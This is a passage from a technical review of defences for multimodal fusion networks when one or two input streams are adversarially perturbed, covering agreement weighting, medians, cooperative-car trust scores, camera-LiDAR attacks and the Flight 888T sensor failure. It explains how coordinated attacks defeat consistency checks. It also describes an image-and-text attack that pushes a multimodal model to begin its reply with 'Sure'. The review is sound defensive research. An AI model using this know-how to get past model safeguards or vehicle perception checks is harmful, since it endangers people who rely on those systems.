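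The design would need changes for a multimodal network because it treats the models as interchangeable and uses the same small network for each. That makes sense for 17 image classifiers but not for a camera, a microphone and a text encoder. Giving each stream its own network would solve this and could also map the embeddings into a common space. None of the experiments described here applied a median, a trimmed mean or a hard vote to the embeddings or predictions of different modalities under attack, so the case for using these methods in multimodal networks is based on arithmetic and analogy.

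A direct test would also need a suitable attack. A median passes gradients to only one stream in each coordinate, and a hard vote passes none, so PGD through the fusion layer could stall, as with a hard choice of expert. The attacker should instead attack the stream directly, for example by pushing its embedding towards a chosen point between the clean streams' embeddings.

### A trusted stream instead of a majority

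A defender who can trust one source does not need most sources to be honest. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) applies this to cars that share features from their LiDAR sensors so that each car can detect objects hidden from its own view. A malicious car can send features that cause false detections. With the paper's method, ROBOSAC, a car first detects objects from its own data alone, then adds the features of a few randomly chosen teammates and compares the two results. If the results are close enough, the car keeps the joint one. Otherwise it tries another selection of teammates, and if no selection passes, it relies on its own data.

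The number of attempts depends on the share of attackers $\eta$ and the number of teammates $s$ in each selection. To include at least one selection without attackers with probability $p$, the car needs at most

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1 - p)}{\ln\left(1 - (1 - \eta)^s\right)} \right\rceil$$

attempts. If 20% of the teammates are malicious, finding five honest ones with 99% probability takes up to 12 attempts. Because the car's own data serves as the reference, the method can in principle work even when most teammates are malicious, where any vote would fail.

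Li and colleagues use a threshold to limit how much the joint result may differ from the car's own. Teammates are most useful when they detect something the car can't, such as a pedestrian behind a lorry, but that is also when the two results differ most, so a strict threshold rejects their help. A loose threshold lets small attacks through.

Using the idea in a single multimodal network requires a stream that the attacker can't alter, but a single-source attacker may choose any stream. If engineers could physically protect one sensor, comparing the other streams with it would identify a bad one, even with only two streams in total. This comparison would only cover what the protected sensor also records.

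## What happens when two streams are perturbed together

With three streams, the defences described so far need two to be clean. If an attacker perturbs two, a rule that discounts the odd stream may discount the only clean one. The damage depends heavily on whether the attack is coordinated, meaning it pushes both streams towards the same wrong answer.

An attacker can coordinate the errors in two streams by picking one wrong answer and running a separate targeted attack on each stream, without optimising the two perturbations together. If a task has only two possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, any two successful attacks agree because there is only one wrong answer. PGD on two streams at once may also produce agreement by itself, because both perturbations raise the same loss. Uncoordinated errors are more likely when two unrelated faults coincide or when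 two attackers have different targets.

### Every expert reads an attacked stream

In the odd-one-out design, each expert leaves out at most one stream. Suppose an attacker perturbs streams 1 and 2 and leaves stream 3 clean.

| Expert | Streams it reads | Attacked streams among them |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 2 and 3 | 1 of 2 |
| $e_2$ | 1 and 3 | 1 of 2 |
| $e_3$ | 1 and 2 | 2 of 2 |
| $e_4$ | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 of 3 |

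No expert reads only stream 3, so attacked data reaches every part of the fused output, whatever weights the classifier assigns. The classifier also has no output for two attacked streams. At best, it can split its probability between streams 1 and 2, which puts the weight on the two experts that each read one clean stream and one attacked stream.

Under a coordinated attack on streams 1 and 2, those two streams match and stream 3 contradicts them. A classifier that compares streams will probably label stream 3 as attacked, because it was trained to give this pattern that label. The layer then relies on $e_3$, the only expert that reads no clean stream. A classifier that looks for traces of PGD would do better, because both attacked embeddings contain them and the clean one does not. If the attack is uncoordinated, all three streams contradict one another, and comparing them gives no reason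 to prefer any of the four outputs.

The network trains only on clean examples and examples with one attacked stream. Expert $e_1$ gets most of its weight in training when stream 1 is under attack and streams 2 and 3 are clean, so training does little to make it robust to an attack on stream 2. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several modalities to future work, and expect a defence to require scaling up both the fusion method and the training. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the odd-one-out network against such attacks.

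### Agreement weights can make the attack worse

The plain agreement rule's failure is easy to calculate. Suppose the first answer is correct and the temperature is still 0.1. The clean stream predicts (0.9, 0.1), and a coordinated attack moves the other two streams to (0.1, 0.9).

| Stream | Prediction | Mean distance from the others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.01 |
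| Attacked | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Attacked | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.4 | 0.50 |

The attacked streams agree perfectly, which halves their mean distance and gives them nearly all the weight. The agreement rule gives the correct answer a probability of 0.11, compared with 0.37 under plain averaging. Both methods choose the wrong answer, but the agreement rule does so with much higher confidence, so a low-confidence alarm is less likely to go off.

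The defence can also make a milder attack succeed when it would otherwise fail. If both attacked streams predict (0.35, 0.65), plain averaging still gives the correct answer a probability of 0.53. The agreement rule gives the clean stream a weight of only 0.03, which lowers that probability to 0.37.

Uncoordinated attacks are less damaging, but the rule gives little protection against them either. Suppose there are three possible answers, the first of which is correct. The clean stream predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the two perturbed streams predict (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The distances between them are equal, so each stream gets a third of the weight and the answers tie. If the clean stream is slightly more confident, at (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), it is further from the other two, so its weight falls to 0.23. The correct answer then gets 0.29 and each wrong one gets 0.36. Plain averaging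 would have given the correct answer the highest score, 0.37.

CONFER sets a minimum weight for an expert that disagrees with the rest. This hurts when only one stream is attacked, because the attacked stream keeps some influence on the result. It would help when two streams are perturbed so that they agree with each other, since the expert that disagrees is then the clean one.

### Medians and votes

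For a single number, the median depends on whether the two attacked values fall on the same side of the clean value. If the clean value is 5 and the attacked values are −100 and 100, the median is still 5. If the attacked values are 90 and 100, the median is 90. An attacker who pushes both values in the same direction therefore controls the result.

Even unrelated perturbations will push some of an embedding's many coordinates in the same direction. If each perturbation moves each coordinate up or down at random, the two perturbed values fall on the same side of the clean value in about half of the coordinates. The coordinate-wise median changes in that half and stays the same in the rest.

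The geometric median depends on the directions of the two perturbations. Suppose both attacked embeddings are a distance $D$ from the clean one.

| Directions of the two perturbations | Shift of the mean | Shift of the geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0 | 0 |
| At right angles | $0.47D$ | $0.30D$ |
| The same | $0.67D$ | $D$ |

Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the middle row is a rough guide to two unrelated faults of equal size. The geometric median still does better than the mean in that case. Under a perfectly coordinated attack, the geometric median moves all the way to the attacked embeddings, while the mean moves only two thirds of the way. Two bad inputs out of three reach the breakdown point of both medians, so only the size of $D$ limits these shifts.

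A hard vote has the same problem. If the two attacked streams vote for different wrong answers, the result is a three-way tie, and if they vote for the same one, it wins two to one. When the scores are averaged, the attacker must still overcome the clean stream's lead. In the earlier example, where each stream scored the right answer 2 points ahead, an attacker perturbing one stream had to push its lead below −4. An attacker perturbing two streams only has to push each lead below −1.

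### Several attackers among cooperating cars

The clearest measurements of this failure come from research on cars that share features from their LiDAR sensors. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car that receives these features from several others, one to four of which are malicious. The receiving car's own data is always clean.

The team compared three defences. LUCIA weights each car by how far its features are from those of the other cars, much like the plain agreement rule. ROBOSAC is the sampling method described earlier, and GLST is the team's new method. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1. Without an attack, the undefended system scored 0.91. The Pretend Benign attack keeps the features looking normal where detection is reliable and concentrates the changes where the receiving car is uncertain.

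| Attackers | No defence | LUCIA | ROBOSAC | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but barely helped against two. With two attackers, its average trust score was 0.68 for honest cars and 0.62 for malicious ones, a difference too small to keep the attacks out. With three attackers, it did slightly worse than no defence, as the arithmetic above suggests.

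These attackers computed their perturbations independently. He and colleagues blame a "pseudo-consensus", in which malicious features resemble one another and so appear trustworthy. This is plausible because every attacker was maximising the same loss, but the paper doesn't report how similar their features were. If they are right, attackers can gain the benefits of coordination without communicating.

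GLST combines three measurements for each car:

- the distance of its features from those of all the other cars, as in LUCIA;
- how far its features depart from a reference at places where the receiving car's own features are strong but its detections are uncertain;
- how closely the overall pattern of its features matches the receiving car's.

For groups of up to three cars, the second measurement uses the receiving car's own features as its reference. For larger groups, it uses an average weighted by the first measurement. The final trust score weights the three measurements by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and scales each car's influence on the fused result. With two attackers, the average score was 0.32 for honest cars and 0.02 for malicious ones.

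The receiving car's own data therefore helps when a vote among the other cars would fail. The scenes contain at most seven cars, so four attackers always outnumber the honest cars, yet GLST kept a precision of 0.67, and 0.68 against four cars using PGD.

However, the tests include no attackers who coordinate, and He and colleagues describe no attack aimed at GLST's trust scores. They also don't report how well the receiving car does on its own, so it is unclear how much of the 0.67 comes from honest teammates' help. Oddly, ROBOSAC's precision rose from 0.49 to 0.75 when a second attacker joined, perhaps partly because it picks teammates at random.

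None of the studies covered here has tested a protected stream in a network that combines different modalities.

### Joint attacks on sound and picture

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, compared attacks on one stream with attacks on two. Their network names the event in a video clip from one frame and the soundtrack, so the joint attack leaves no clean stream. MIT-MUSIC contains recordings of 11 musical instruments, and Kinetics-Sounds contains 27 kinds of human activity. These are the accuracies under PGD:

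| Dataset | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | 88.46% | 13.46% | 1.92% | 0.00% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 72.42% | 6.22% | 1.90% | 0.77% |

Attacking the picture alone was already enough to make the network fail, so attacking the sound as well could add very little. A weaker, single-step attack shows the difference better. On MIT-MUSIC, accuracy was 51.92% with the sound attacked, 45.19% with the picture attacked and 15.38% with both. (Another table in the paper gives 25.00% for the picture attack.)

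Learned gates did not help against the joint single-step attack. Plain concatenation scored 15.38%, and adding gates lowered this to 13.46%. Summing the embeddings scored 3.85%, or 4.81% with gates. Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between the streams makes a network more vulnerable when both are attacked.

Their defence tries to repair each embedding separately. It stores clean embeddings from the training data and replaces each new one with a combination of a few stored ones. A training penalty also pushes the sound and picture embeddings of the same clip apart, which is meant to make each stream's embeddings more compact. On MIT-MUSIC, the two parts together raised accuracy under the joint single-step attack from 15.38% to 42.31%, while accuracy on clean clips rose slightly to 90.38%.

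Unlike most methods covered here, this defence doesn't need a clean stream. But its training penalty pushes the embeddings apart, which works against the common space that rules such as the median need. Tian and Xu also tried the reverse penalty, which pulls the embeddings together. Without the stored embeddings, it reached 31.73% under the joint attack, compared with 36.54% for the original penalty.

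An existing defence called PCL also scored 36.54% under the joint attack. It scored 37.50% with only the picture attacked and 81.73% with only the sound attacked, so the model was barely using the sound. The joint attack was therefore effectively an attack on the picture alone, and the defence lowered clean accuracy by nearly 5 points. A joint attack score should be read alongside the scores for each stream attacked alone.

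### Models that receive two replaced streams

In a more recent test of ten models that accept video, sound and text, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, 2026) replaced whole streams instead of perturbing them. They started with three streams about the same subject, such as a barking dog, then replaced one, two or all three with material about other subjects. Each of the 255 questions has eight combinations of clean and replaced streams, and each combination has a real and a synthetic version, for a total of 4,080 cases.

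Each question requires the model to recognise the subject and know a fact about it. The five options are the original answer, three wrong answers and a refusal to answer. People recognised the subject from any single stream at least 93% of the time, so the benchmark comes close to the ideal case in which each stream is enough on its own.

The team chose each replacement independently from the 26 other subjects, so two replacements show the same subject only about one time in 26. With two streams replaced, the three streams usually show three different subjects, so these cases test uncoordinated disagreement.

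The paper gives conflicting accounts of how annotators labelled these cases. One passage says the remaining clean stream is usually enough, so the original answer is still correct. Another says more streams must support the correct option than any other. An appendix tells annotators to choose abstention when the streams show different subjects and the evidence conflicts. Taken literally, this instruction would make abstention correct in nearly every case with two replacements.

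According to the published counts, annotators chose abstention in only 0.39% to 3.92% of these cases, depending on which streams were replaced and whether the material was real. In almost all cases, therefore, a model gets credit for giving the answer that the one clean stream supports.

The answer options may explain this. Most replacement subjects match none of the three wrong options, which leaves the original answer as the only one supported. If each wrong option belongs to one other subject, this happens in $(23/26)^2$, or about 78%, of cases. Most of the rest should be ties, but the annotators recorded far fewer ties than that, so the explanation is incomplete. Still, the options give a hint about which stream is clean, which a car with two faulty sensors would not have.

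The table shows averages over the ten models on the synthetic material, without step-by-step reasoning.

| Streams replaced | Accuracy | Models abstained | Annotators chose abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 81.2% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 61.6% | 24.0% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 52.6% | 52.0% | 97.6% |

When two streams were replaced, the models answered wrongly in about 15% of cases and abstained in 24%. The benchmark counts nearly all these abstentions as errors, although abstaining seems sensible when three streams contradict one another. When all three were replaced, abstaining was almost always correct, but the models still answered about half the time.

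Accuracy was 79.6% when only the text was clean, 68.7% when only the video was clean and 36.4% when only the sound was clean. The models mostly relied on the text, even though people found the subject equally easy to recognise in all three streams. Al Nazi and colleagues note that 36.4% is lower than the accuracy with all three streams replaced, and conclude that the sound misleads the models. But the two figures aren't comparable, because the correct response is to answer when the sound is clean and to abstain when all three streams are replaced.

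With two streams replaced, removing the answer options cut the accuracy of two versions of Qwen3-Omni from about 66% to about 6%. The multiple-choice scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can find the one clean stream without help.

The models' confidence was also a poor warning of errors. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% with clean streams to 70.5% with two replaced, but its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. Newer models may do better. The benchmark has no version in which both replacements show the same wrong subject, which would test coordinated disagreement.

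### One cause can affect two sensors

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that a single physical object can mislead both the camera and the LiDAR of a self-driving car. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the laser measurements, so changing the shape perturbs both streams at once.

In recorded driving scenes, fusion software from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, missed the altered objects more than 90% of the time. In simulation, a car running Apollo hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and a normal one in none. Cao and colleagues also printed the objects and found that real sensors could miss them, but tested the camera and LiDAR together only at miniature scale. Because the camera and LiDAR both miss the object, a check for disagreement between them finds nothing wrong.

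Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated the opposite error, in which both sensors report an object that isn't there. They added a matching false car or pedestrian to the camera and LiDAR data of 400 driving scenes. The detector accepted 85.5% of the false objects.

This digital simulation assumed that an attacker could produce such sensor data. Khan and Hasan didn't test a false object that appears in only one sensor's data. Their detector is based on PointPillars, which was designed for LiDAR data, so the false LiDAR points alone might have been enough to fool it. The result shows that the detector accepts false data when the sensors agree, but not how much their agreement contributed.

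Two sensors can also agree on a wrong value by accident. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany Flight 888T, an Airbus A320 on a check flight, crashed into the sea off southern France, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight and never moved again.

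The aviation site Code7700, citing the bureau's full report, adds that the two blocked sensors stuck at almost identical values. The third sensor appears to have kept working, so the two faulty sensors agreed with each other and disagreed with the working one. The accident summary *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the blockage disabled the aircraft's normal protection against stalling. The crew lost control while checking that protection.

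According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers had rinsed the aircraft without shielding the sensors properly, and water entered at least two of them and later froze. The crew didn't know that the sensors were blocked. Investigators blamed the crew's lack of training for such flights as well as the blocked sensors. The two readings probably matched, without anyone coordinating them, because the sensors froze within minutes of each other in steady flight.

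### Refusing to answer

If two of three streams are perturbed, a system can still detect that they disagree with the clean one, but not which side is right. It could answer only when all three agree. This would stop coordinated and uncoordinated attacks on two streams, as long as the third is clean and is enough to determine the right answer by itself. It wouldn't help if every stream is wrong in the same way, as with the objects that evade both camera and LiDAR.

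A unanimity rule loses more correct answers on clean inputs when the streams often disagree. On EPIC-Kitchens, a system that required the streams to agree on their first choice could answer correctly in at most 12.1% of clips, the accuracy of sound alone. On KITTI, the rule should lose far fewer correct answers, though an attacker could still force refusals through a single stream. None of the studies here tested a unanimity rule against PGD on two streams, and the benchmark of replaced streams shows that general-purpose models don't reliably abstain on their own.

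A detector may also find differences between streams that agree on the top prediction. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) tests this with FlowGuard, a defence for models that read text and images. The attack optimises both inputs so that the model is most likely to begin its reply with "Sure". Without a defence, 86.4% of the attacks succeeded. FlowGuard compares the probabilities of all possible next words given the text alone, the image alone and both together. These distributions still differed in the words ranked below the top one, which exposed the attack.

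This is the most direct test here of a consistency check against a coordinated attack, but the attack aligned only the top word. An attacker who knew about FlowGuard could try to align the rest of the distribution too, which would be a much harder test.

### Checking against earlier readings

A system that runs continuously can compare each stream with its own recent past, as Zhou and colleagues proposed but did not test. This check could in principle catch two streams that suddenly change together, because it does not rely on a majority. It requires a period in which the streams were clean and a good forecast of how they should change.

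A check for sudden changes would miss an error that an attacker introduces slowly. It would also miss an object that misleads both sensors from the moment it comes into view, and it does not work on a single photograph or a short clip with no history.

On Flight 888T, the suspicious sign was that the two sensors stayed in the same position for about 40 minutes, including during the return to the airport. A program could look for readings that stay constant while the aircraft's speed and height change. It would have to allow for long periods of level flight, when the true angle barely changes.

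### More streams or more experts

A system needs five streams to correct two faults by majority if each stream can determine the answer alone, or six if it takes two streams together to determine it. The streams must also be able to fail separately, so five streams computed from one camera and one LiDAR would not be enough. Testing this would require new data, because the benchmarks used for the odd-one-out network have too few streams.

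With only three streams, a designer could add an expert for each single stream. The odd-one-out design already has experts for the three pairs and the full set, so the experts would then cover all seven non-empty subsets. The classifier would output seven probabilities, one for each possible set of clean streams.

Training would have to include attacks on each pair of streams. With three streams and ten steps of PGD, each example would need 90 gradient computations through an encoder instead of 30, because an attack on a pair goes through two encoders. The experts would process 12 embeddings in total instead of 9. But six streams would need 63 experts that process 192 embeddings in total, compared with 36 embeddings in the original design.

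At least one of the new experts would read only clean data, but the classifier would still have to identify it. If streams 1 and 2 agree and stream 3 contradicts them, the cause could be an attack on stream 3 or a coordinated attack on the other two. If training contains both cases equally often and disagreement is the only evidence, the classifier should give each explanation a probability of one half.

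Adding experts could make the network worse against a single-source attacker. If only stream 3 is attacked, half of the weight would go to the expert that reads only that stream. Traces of the attack or a protected stream could help the classifier decide, but adding experts provides neither. When two streams are perturbed, even perfect detection would leave the network with one stream, and its accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens would be between 12.1% and 19.0%. Nobody appears to have tested the seven-expert design.

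### Sturdier encoders

An encoder whose output changes less under attack helps no matter how many streams the attacker controls, and it doesn't require a majority of unattacked streams, an independent sensor or a way to identify the attacked streams. But the encoders must be trained on attacks, which takes more compute than training only the fusion layer and often lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

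Training has to cover several streams. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, cites a finding that training against attacks on one channel can make a model less robust to attacks on the others. The researchers who found this proposed training on attacks on several channels instead. The training penalty in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* also covers all streams, which should limit the combined effect of two perturbations.

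Tian and Xu's defence has a similar purpose and was tested against a joint attack, but the improvement to 42.31% came against a single-step attack. The certified defence MMCert allows changes in every stream, so its guarantee also covers two-source attacks. But an attacker who slightly changes every pixel of an image would exceed MMCert's limit on the number of changed elements.
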